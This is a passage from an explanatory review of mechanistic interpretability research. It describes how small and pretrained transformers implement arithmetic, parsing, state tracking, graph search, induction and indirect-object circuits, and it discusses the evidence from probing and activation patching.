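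McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A network adding modulo a prime can't split the problem into exact remainders, but each circle still narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the circles well. The researchers predict that a network needs a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs matched this. Without such a prediction, a description general enough to cover every network might explain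 little about any of them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock arises in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in Zhong and colleagues' trained models. At this stage, a clock should produce points on the rim of a circle, while a pizza should produce a filled disc of midpoints. Both models produced the disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. If this is right, the multiplication takes place in the MLP rather than the attention heads. The rest of Nanda and colleagues' account could still be correct, because they measured the sine and cosine of the sum after the MLP. The two models did differ on the measures Zhong and colleagues designed, so the dispute is partly about how different two procedures must be to count as separate algorithms.

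Neither account explains why a given network learns frequencies such as 14 and 35 when others would work. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the features emerge in two-layer networks through a "lottery ticket" mechanism. Roughly, random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage, which training amplifies.

### Carries and the cascade of nines

Ordinary addition requires a model to move carries between columns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit sums. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so memorising the answers would not have been enough. They found that the model handles each digit of the answer almost separately, using a few simple subtasks. One adds the two digits in a column and keeps only the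 last digit of the result. Another checks whether the column produces a carry, and a third checks whether its digits add up to 9, in which case the column passes on any carry it receives.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the digits in that column, another checks the next column to the right, and a third checks the column after that. Quirke and Barez tested this by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums that need no carries, disabling the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to about 0.08. The MLP then combines the three results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it uses a memorised table of 60 entries, but they did not test this. If they are right, the model runs a general procedure that includes a small lookup table.

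Looking at three columns is not always enough. In 445 + 555, the ones column adds up to 10 and the other two add up to 9:

| Column | Sum of the digits | Does it send a carry to the left? |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | only if it receives one |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | only if it receives one |
| Ones | 5 + 5 = 10 | yes |

The carry from the ones column passes through both nines, and the answer is 1,000. A model that writes the answer from left to right therefore has to work out every carry before it writes the leading 1.

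The thousands digit in this example depends on a column three places away, outside the three columns the model uses for each digit. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would fail on such sums. It did have a high loss on them, but it could handle 45 + 55. The correct prediction supports their account, but one of the model's errors fits it less well. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* reports that the one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901, although three columns should have been enough to get the hundreds digit right.

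That later study trained 46 models on sums of 5 to 15 digits, subtractions, or both, and describes a procedure that handles cascades. Each column gets one of three values: definite carry, definite no carry, or uncertain, which means its digits add up to 9. The values combine from left to right, and an uncertain value takes on the value of the next column. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain, but the ones column has a definite carry, so they carry too. The ones column can never be uncertain because there is no column to its right.

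Random training data rarely tests this procedure. For ten-digit sums, the deepest cascades make up about 3 in 10,000 questions, so the researchers devoted 60% of the training data to these and other hard cases. Adding more cascades to the data sped up training but did not make the early models accurate. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers and three heads. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. Of those 29, 27 could add, and an automated search found every subtask that the procedure requires in all 27.

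Finding the parts doesn't prove that the model uses them as described, so the researchers also ran causal tests on four of the models. When they patched in a state that changed only the deciding carry, only the affected digit of the answer changed. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components that formed the proposed circuit and replaced the rest with their average outputs. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. With a harsher replacement, the circuit retained 62%, so it is faithful but probably not complete.

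The written procedure settles every carry by the equals sign, but in the models the settled carry became readable only as they wrote the answer. The researchers could not show that any single head picks out the deciding column, and the heads that do each subtask differ from model to model. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* found another arrangement in two-layer models that see all positions at once. The first layer mostly adds the digits, attention in the second layer finds the columns that need a carried 1, and the last MLP adds it.

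Subtraction has the same structure, with borrows in place of carries. A column borrows if its top digit is smaller and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column alone doesn't determine whether it borrows. Subtraction is also harder because the sign can change the whole answer, since 325 − 129 is 196 but 325 − 329 is −4. The proposed procedure calculates both possible differences for each column and chooses between them after determining the sign. Models trained on both operations reused much of their addition circuitry for subtraction. In one model that started from the weights of an addition model, 88% of the inserted components took part in addition and 83% in subtractions with a positive answer.

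The first circuit researchers identified for subtraction in a six-digit model lacked several attention heads, and it retained only about half of the accuracy on positive answers and 37% on negative ones. The researchers had left these heads out because disabling any one of them did little harm while the others still carried the same borrow. Restoring about ten such components brought accuracy back to at least 94% of its original level.

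### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Long multiplication combines many more digits. In 12 × 34, the ones column is 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and the hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which gives 408. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digit pairs, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, which determine the carry.

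Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers with two layers and four heads on this task. The numbers and answers started with the ones digit, so the leading-digit problem did not arise. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the model got fewer than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The two-layer model also got only about 1% of its training examples right, so it had not memorised them, as a model in the early stage of grokking would have.

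The same two-layer design succeeded with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. The first training examples included the intermediate products and running sums. In each round, the researchers then removed eight tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The final model got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, and ordinary training must fail because it does not find weights that work.

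Bai and colleagues found that in the first layer of the successful model, each head attends to one digit from each number, and the model stores the result at an earlier position in the text. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the stored results needed to compute it. For the third digit from the right, these include the three pairs in its own column and pairs from lower columns that determine the carry. Bai and colleagues describe this as storing and retrieving partial products, but a head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors. This average identifies the pair but is not yet their product, so a later component may have to do the multiplication.

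They also changed single digits in the question and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the model with ordinary training, some of the digits that should influence the middle of the answer had little effect on it. A probe could read each column's running total (its products plus the incoming carry) much more accurately from the successful model than from the ordinary one. The successful model also represented digits with Fourier features, which researchers had already found in pretrained models. Its representations of the ten digits formed two stacked pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd.

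Based on these observations, Bai and colleagues kept the ordinary training data but added a second objective that rewarded the model when each column's running total could be read from two heads in the second layer. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without written working. This supports their diagnosis that the model had failed to gather information from distant digits, but does not prove it. The running total also gives the model most of the answer to each column, and an easier target might help whatever the original obstacle was. They also cite an earlier study in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning on multiplication, so the total failure of their 12-layer model may not extend to much larger ones.

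*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication involves distant information only because the digits are written in a single line. If the products of all digit pairs are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This shows how much the layout matters, but the grid also pairs up the digits before the model starts, which a language model reading ordinary text has to learn to do itself.

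### Control of the model and its data

Bai and colleagues could attribute the failure on multiplication to training because they kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training. Researchers who study a finished commercial model can't do this, and they usually can't remove a type of sum from its training data or restart it with different random weights. With small models, Nanda and colleagues could rule out memorisation by holding back 70% of all possible sums, and the addition researchers could separate a stable procedure from the accidents of one training run by comparing 27 models that solved the same task.

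Small models can also show when a plausible account is wrong. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to convert a number *N* to base *B* and report the digit in position *D*, counting from zero on the right. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digit in position 1 is 15. The standard formula calculates *B*^*D*, divides *N* by it, rounds down and takes the remainder after dividing by *B*. The models were 99.83% accurate on new combinations of *N* and *B*, and linear probes read *B*^*D* and the quotient almost perfectly from the input position that held *D*. Many researchers would have taken these results as a sign that the models follow the formula.

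Patching gave a different result. Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer positions received from the *D* position with information from another question. If the other question differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed, although a quotient depends on both. If it differed only in *D*, the answer switched to that of the other question 99.84% of the time. The *D* position therefore passed on which digit to report, not the quotient that the probes had found there. Probes could largely read some of the intermediate values even before training, when the model could not do the task. A search for the circuit found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D* that met only at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat refuted one algorithm on the route they tested but did not identify the one the model uses, because they did not work out how it combines *N*, *B*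 and *D*.

These methods can show what a particular small network does, but a network trained on a broad range of text may solve the same sums differently. It has to share its components among many tasks, and nobody designs its training data to include enough long cascades. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* does not claim that its results transfer to large models. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that the model solved with a single circuit. The results on modular addition give another reason for caution. Changing only the attention changed the procedure, at least by the measures of Zhong and colleagues, while the task, the training data and the perfect accuracy stayed the same.

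## Small transformers trained on grammars, state tracking, search and logic

Column addition follows a fixed order, and only a carry passes from one column to the next. Parsing and search are less orderly. A parser has to work out which words belong together, sometimes before it has read the words that determine the grouping, and a search for a route has to handle dead ends. Researchers have trained small transformers on artificial versions of parsing and search.

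### Parsing an artificial grammar

A context-free grammar builds strings by replacing symbols with other symbols. In English, a sentence can become a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the noun phrase can become an article and a noun. Here is a much smaller grammar:

S → A B

A → 1 2, or 1 2 1

B → 1 2, or 2 2

Someone who has read only 1 2 1 can't tell where A ends. If the whole string is 1 2 1 2, A is 1 2. If it is 1 2 1 2 2, A is 1 2 1. The standard way to handle such ambiguity is dynamic programming, which solves small pieces of a problem and stores the results for use in larger pieces. The parser fills in a table *D*(*i*, *j*, *X*), which records whether the symbol *X* can produce the characters after position *i* up to position *j*. For a rule *X* → *Y Z*,

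*D*(*i*, *j*, *X*) is true if *D*(*i*, *k*, *Y*) and *D*(*k*, *j*, *Z*) are both true for some *k* between *i* and *j*.

In the string 1 2 1 2 2, *D*(0, 3, A) and *D*(3, 5, B) are true, so *D*(0, 5, S) is true. The parser also stores *D*(0, 2, A), which is true but doesn't help derive *D*(0, 5, S).

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers from scratch on strings from grammars of this kind. The models used the smallest GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The hardest grammar has seven levels of symbols and produces strings of about 250 characters, each a 1, 2 or 3. It allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, far too many to memorise. Given the first 50 characters of a new string, the models usually completed it according to the grammar's rules.

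The training data contained only strings, not their parse trees. Even so, linear probes on the last layer could largely recover which symbol each character came from at every level of the tree. At a middle level of the hardest grammar, the probes were 94% accurate on the trained model and 45% on a network with random weights. At the level just below the root, the figures were 86% and 69%. Probes on a model trained to fill in missing characters instead of continuing the string were only 78% accurate at that level. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this model had little need for the upper levels because it could fill a gap using the 20 or so characters around it.

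A probe could also identify a phrase's symbol by reading only the position where the phrase ends, as if the model had stored A at the third character of 1 2 1 2 2 and B at the fifth. To combine the two, a parser has to look back from the end of B to the end of A. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the remaining attention was stronger between the ends of neighbouring phrases. They conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, although they can't say which version, because a parser can fill in the table in an enormous number of orders.

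Their comparison models weaken the argument from attention. In two of them, attention depended only on position, so it could not be directed at the ends of phrases. Both still matched the hardest grammar's probabilities more closely than the ordinary GPT-2 design, whose position encoding seems poorly suited to this task. Probes also recovered the tree from them about as well as from the best models. Attention between phrase ends therefore can't be necessary for learning these grammars, though a model that has it may use it. As with probes generally, a model may not use the information they recover.

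The models did badly when the beginning of a string contained errors. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each character a 15% chance of being replaced at random, and the success rate fell to about 30%. Adding errors to a tenth of the training data raised it to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error. An exact parser would reject a faulty string, so this failure doesn't rule out that the models learned an exact algorithm. A more serious limitation is that all the strings came from trees with the same number of levels, so high scores don't show that the procedure would work on deeper trees.

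### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Following the ball in a cup game is an example of state tracking. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a version with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, where the model had to give the full order after each rearrangement. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, an openly available model pretrained on broad text, on this task. For comparison, they used Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, some pretrained and others trained from scratch.

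Li and colleagues described in advance four procedures a model might use, and worked out what results each would produce in several tests. The first updates the order one rearrangement at a time, using one layer for each. The second, for three objects, needs the same few layers however long the sequence is. The third, which they call the associative algorithm, merges neighbouring rearrangements and then merges the results, as in the shortcut that Liu and colleagues had proved possible. The fourth begins with parity, which is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even.

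Parity narrows down the answer because an even number of swaps can put three cups in only three of their six possible orders. A model can find the parity in a few layers by counting the odd rearrangements, and then use merging to choose among the remaining orders. Li and colleagues call this combination the parity-associative algorithm, and they knew of no earlier proposal for it.

To tell the procedures apart, the researchers used two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They then patched the altered run at one layer, restoring the original values from the start of the text up to some position. If the model combines neighbouring rearrangements, information about the first one spreads further along the text, and the stretch they must restore doubles with each layer. If the model works through the rearrangements one by one, the stretch grows by one position per layer.

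The stretch roughly doubled in every type of model Li and colleagues examined closely, which rules out the step-by-step procedure. In some models, however, restoring a stretch of intermediate length brought back part of the answer with the wrong parity, because the early layers had already passed on the parity of the altered sequence. In these models, a probe could read the parity from early layers. After about the second layer, the probe gave the right order of three objects a probability of one in three, the most that parity alone allows. Some early attention heads concentrated on odd rearrangements. The clearest example did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model. Li and colleagues caution that a model could show all these signs and still differ from the proposed procedure in its details.

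The order of the training examples alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity version, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity version if not, and size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also change which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Pretrained Pythia models consistently switched to the parity version if first trained on parity, while models trained from scratch always learned the associative algorithm if they first learned to predict sequences with a simple topic structure.

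Both kinds of model were perfect up to about the training length of 100 and then failed abruptly, though associative models generally did better on longer sequences. In the parity models, the parity stayed correct up to somewhat longer lengths than the full order did. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use a brittle, perhaps partly memorised, method to choose among the remaining orders. They also trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five learned to handle 25 rearrangements, but only the two associative ones managed the move from 25 to 50.

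### Climbing a tree

Tracking a shuffle involves no choices, whereas search does. Take a tree with the root A and these edges:

A → B, A → C, C → D, C → E, E → F, E → G

The task is to find the path from A to G. At A, a model that searches forwards has to choose between B, which is a dead end, and C. Working backwards from G is easier, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found that a small transformer had learned this method, known as backward chaining. For the tree above, it would proceed as follows:

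| Layer | What the attention head does | Path at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal | G |
| 2 | finds the edge that ends in G | E → G |
| 3 | finds the edge that ends in E | C → E → G |
| 4 | finds the edge that ends in C | A → C → E → G |

The path has now reached the current node, A, so the next step is C.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. It had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. The training set had 150,000 trees of 16 nodes, with the edges in random order. The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. By the researchers' formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees, so the model could not have memorised them.

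If the account is right, the head in layer 3 should supply only the node two edges above the goal. In their main test, they replaced this head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place, and did the same for the other layers. Performance stayed close to that of the intact model for goals up to five edges away, which is the furthest that six layers can climb because the first layer only prepares the edges.

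The model uses additional methods for more distant goals in 16-node trees. Positions whose tokens carry no useful information, such as commas, serve as working memory. At each of these spare positions, before it has read the goal, the model climbs the tree from some other node, which usually depends on the position. If the last position holds a path from C to the goal and a spare position holds one from A to C, the model can join them. When Brinkmann and colleagues patched the spare positions after layer 4, the model's output was unaffected for goals up to four edges away, barely changed for goals five edges away, and changed greatly for more distant goals.

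The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours any child of the current node that has children of its own. At A, it would pick C over B regardless of the goal. The heuristic works well on long paths because a tree of 16 nodes then has few nodes left for side branches, so the wrong child often has no children. The score of 99.7% therefore combines an algorithm that is reliable up to five edges with methods that depend partly on luck. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues expect other orders to involve minor variations.

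### Larger graphs

In a general graph a node can have several parents, so working backwards also involves choices. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers on graphs with one-way edges and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. The task is equivalent to a simple kind of proof, in which "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" is an edge. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

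The training data largely determined whether a six-layer model learned to search graphs of up to 41 nodes. Random graphs seldom require a lookahead of more than one or two. A model trained on 883 million of them did badly at a lookahead of five, even though some of its training graphs required that much. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. A model trained on this set was almost perfect on every type of graph they tested.

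Saparov and colleagues propose that the model merges paths. Each node's position stores the set of nodes which that node can reach. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, the model merges their sets and records that node 1 can reach node 5. It does this for all nodes at once, and the reach of each node can double with every layer, as in the associative algorithm for shuffles. To test this explanation, the researchers altered individual attention weights and traced which parts of the input each important weight depended on. The merging procedure explained almost all of the examples they tested in the trained models, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained model.

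Six doublings would cover 64 steps, but a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle none longer than 14. Saparov and colleagues attribute this to the model's merges, many of which did not combine the largest sets available. Training had never required them to, since the model had more layers than it needed for 12 steps.

Larger graphs were also harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starts for each graph size, and the share that mastered the training data fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau sooner but were not consistently better at getting past it. A lack of layers is unlikely to explain the difficulty, since theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) suggests that the number required grows only with the logarithm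 of the graph's size.

Letting the model write out its search reduced the number of layers it needed, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows, by constructing suitable weights, that one layer is enough to write out a path through a tree. As with multiplication, the obstacle seems to be training rather than what the architecture can represent. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scaling up will not produce robust search under standard training, though they say much larger models might behave differently. Their models were small and trained only on search problems, so the result is weak evidence about large models trained on broad text.

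### Logic with unfamiliar symbols

A procedure should also work when the symbols change. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, tested this with logic problems such as the following:

Rules: if B then A; if A and B then C. Fact: B. Query: C?

Their models had 10 layers and 60 to 75 million parameters. They learned from scratch to write out forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. Here B gives A, and A and B give C, so the answer is yes. The problems contained up to 20 symbols and 40 rules, and every symbol was a single token. The researchers withheld 100 tokens from the training problems to use as new symbols in the test.

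Standard models did well with familiar symbols but failed even when only the query symbol was new. One reason is that the new symbols had never been the correct output during training, so training had lowered their probability in every context. When a step required a new symbol, the model left it out or wrote a familiar one instead.

Lazić and colleagues identified another cause in the output matrix. Each token *i* has a vector *Wᵢ* in this matrix, and its logit measures how well that vector matches the model's final vector. If two tokens never appear in training, their vectors become more and more alike. For ordinary gradient descent, the researchers prove that one training step changes the distance between them so that

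‖*Wᵢ*′ − *Wⱼ*′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ + η*r*²*p*) ‖*Wᵢ* − *Wⱼ*‖,

where the primes mark the vectors after the step. The learning rate is η, λ is the strength of weight decay, and *r* is the maximum length of the final vector. The highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example is *p*. As the model learns never to write these tokens, *p* approaches zero. Once *r*²*p* is smaller than λ, the factor in brackets is below 1 and the vectors move closer together with every step. The researchers saw the same collapse with the more complicated training method they actually used, which the proof doesn't cover.

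These models use the same vectors to read their input, so unseen symbols are also almost identical as inputs. A model then has trouble distinguishing "if U1 then U2" from "if U2 then U1", which no logical procedure can correct.

Copy attention uses extra attention heads to help a model write new symbols. These heads add the input vectors of the tokens they attend to directly to the final vector, which raises those tokens' logits. With copy attention, a model trained on 9,600 different symbols could handle a new symbol in the query. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols learned to do this early in training but then lost the ability. When every symbol in the problem was new, copy attention failed however many symbols the model had trained on, as one would expect if the vectors had collapsed.

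To prevent the collapse, Lazić and colleagues froze the token vectors at their random starting values, which are easy to tell apart. The models could then solve problems containing only new symbols, and copy attention made them more accurate. Active forgetting, which resets the vectors to new random values every 100 steps, also worked if the model had copy attention or enough variety in its training symbols. If the resets stopped after 10,000 steps, standard models lost the ability. Most models with copy attention kept it even though the vectors collapsed again, apparently because their attention was precise enough to pick out small differences. Frozen or constantly reset vectors suit general-purpose models poorly, because these models benefit from learning what their tokens have in common.

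Some collapse also occurs in Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.78 between unused tokens and 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on logic problems, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. This matters to developers who assign meanings to reserved tokens. Users who make up a new name are less likely to have this problem, because the model will usually split the name into familiar tokens.

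### Longer inputs and new symbols

In principle, merging works at any length if the model has enough layers, but the learned versions became unreliable at or soon after the longest lengths in their training data. Only the tree model clearly ran out of layers. The graph model had spare layers that it never learned to use fully. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and 12 rounds of merging would cover 4,096 rearrangements, so its failure soon after 100 rearrangements probably also comes from training. It may not have learned to use positions beyond those in its fine-tuning data, or its merges may work only over the spans that the data required.

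Lazić and colleagues overcame the failure on new symbols by changing how they treated the token vectors, while keeping the same kind of problems and the same number of layers. This suggests that a model can learn the steps of forward chaining independently of particular symbols and still fail because it can't read or write the new ones. The tree model is instead limited by its six layers, and changing its token vectors would not add another.

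On inputs within their range, the tree and graph models do far more than recall examples. The best-supported accounts describe procedures that would count as algorithms for inputs of limited size. But in tests that used only larger inputs, these models' errors could look much like those of a model that always used heuristics.

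## Circuits for grammatical patterns in pretrained models

Most of the models in the last two sections learned from data that researchers had designed for a single task. A pretrained model learns from ordinary text, so anyone who wants to study one of its procedures has to isolate it with carefully chosen prompts. Researchers often use short sentences in which a relation between earlier words determines the next one:

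| Text so far | What should follow | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the mat. The cat | sat | "sat" followed "cat" before |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John is the giver |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | "keys" is plural |
| I know what the lion ate | a full stop | "what" already stands for the food |

Templates with interchangeable names, nouns and verbs can generate thousands of such sentences. Changing one word, such as "keys" to "key", gives a matching sentence with a different answer, which makes the task convenient for activation patching. Lee and colleagues were referring to such tasks when they complained about grammatical pattern matching.

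### Induction heads

The simplest of these mechanisms completes the first row of the table. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers implement this mechanism. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the later head, called an induction head, uses this record to attend to "sat" and raises that word's logit.

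The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. If every token in the sequence is different, the rule is an exact algorithm for repeating it. On ordinary text, the rule is only a heuristic, because the second sentence about the cat may well continue differently.

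Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Their evidence was causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a causal test in somewhat larger models, on synthetic token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

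### Finding the indirect object

Mary is the indirect object of "gave" in the second row. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes such sentences. The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues propose that it follows a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

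They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. In the order in which the model runs, it works as follows:

1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went". Both pass on where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. They use it to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
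4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The remaining two classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may limit the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name movers copy the correct name only when the main name movers are disabled. Disabling all the main name movers reduced the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%.

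Step 2 passes a location to step 3, rather than a name. When Wang and colleagues gave the heads in step 2 values that indicated a different location, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Values from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The location of the first "John" therefore behaves like an intermediate variable in a program. The S-inhibition heads also pass on the name, but it matters less. In a regression reported in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the location has a weight of 2.31 and the name 0.99.

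### Testing the indirect-object circuit

The circuit contains 26 heads at particular positions, which make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. To measure its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything else with its average over sentences containing three different names, which preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information that a name is repeated. The circuit alone retained 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so this score is not enough to tell which circuit is closer to the model's full mechanism.

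Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should harm its performance as much as it harms the whole model's. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two results differ most, the difference was up to 87% of the original logit difference, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer. The circuit also relies on MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. The model could not do the task without any MLPs after the first layer, and the study does not explain what they contribute.

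The three-step algorithm gives no answer if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. Adding a sentence that repeated John's name instead caused no such increase. The algorithm correctly predicts which change is harmful, but it doesn't explain why the model still ranked "Mary" higher in about three-quarters of cases.

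Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on similar sentences and found that it outperformed the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. When Mary's name occurred three times, the figures were 3.17 and 1.23. This happened because the test procedure averages out everything outside the circuit. The second "John" is then the only place where the circuit can detect a repeated name, so it always suppresses "John". The original faithfulness test could not reveal this because its sentences repeated only one name. Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered sentences. These contained all of the original heads plus some extra connections, which suggests that the model adapts its usual circuit.

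A complete account of the model should also reproduce its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the circuit gave the same answer as the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. On new sentences, adding 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75% and barely changed the agreement on correct answers.

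Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read from an object such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the extended circuit had newly reproduced. The object should be irrelevant to an algorithm that only discards repeated names. GPT-2 small therefore seems to run something close to the proposed algorithm, with other influences that are usually too weak to change the answer. The model made errors on fewer than 1% of the test sentences, so the original account still covers most of its behaviour on this task. Later work, such as *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), studies the task in larger models.

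### Singular and plural

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model has to make the verb agree with the plural "keys", not the nearer singular "cabinet". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of agreement in Pythia-70M, using sparse features instead of whole heads. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The comparison gives features an advantage, because their circuits also include error terms, and removing these from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

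Marks and colleagues studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" rather than "do". The circuit they found has two pathways. One detects that the subject is singular and promotes singular verbs in general. The other also detects the singular subject, then uses features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause ("that the managers like") to move the subject's number to the end of the clause. Much of this circuit also handles prepositional phrases such as "to the cabinet", so the model processes the two structures in mostly the same way. The researchers limited the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and at that size its faithfulness was only 0.21.

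*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller and more effective circuit in Pythia-1B. Ten neurons at the subject respond mainly to plurals, one attention head moves the subject's number to the last position, and eight neurons there adjust the choice of verb. Replacing the values of these parts with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in their values from a matching sentence with "key" in place of "keys" moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. The results were similar for relative clauses and for sentences from Wikipedia. Nearly all of the head's effect passes through a single direction in its output, so the intermediate variable is close to a scalar that distinguishes singular from plural. Yao and colleagues do not regard the circuit as complete, because another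 head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the circuit continued to change. Two attention heads carried the information about the subject's number at first, and a third later carried most of it. The circuit also came to depend on fewer neurons. Accuracy fell from 99.0% early in training to 94.8% by the end. The errors at the end of training occurred in sentences where the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys". A procedure that used only the subject's number would not make these errors, so the nearer noun probably still influences the verb.

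### Fillers and gaps

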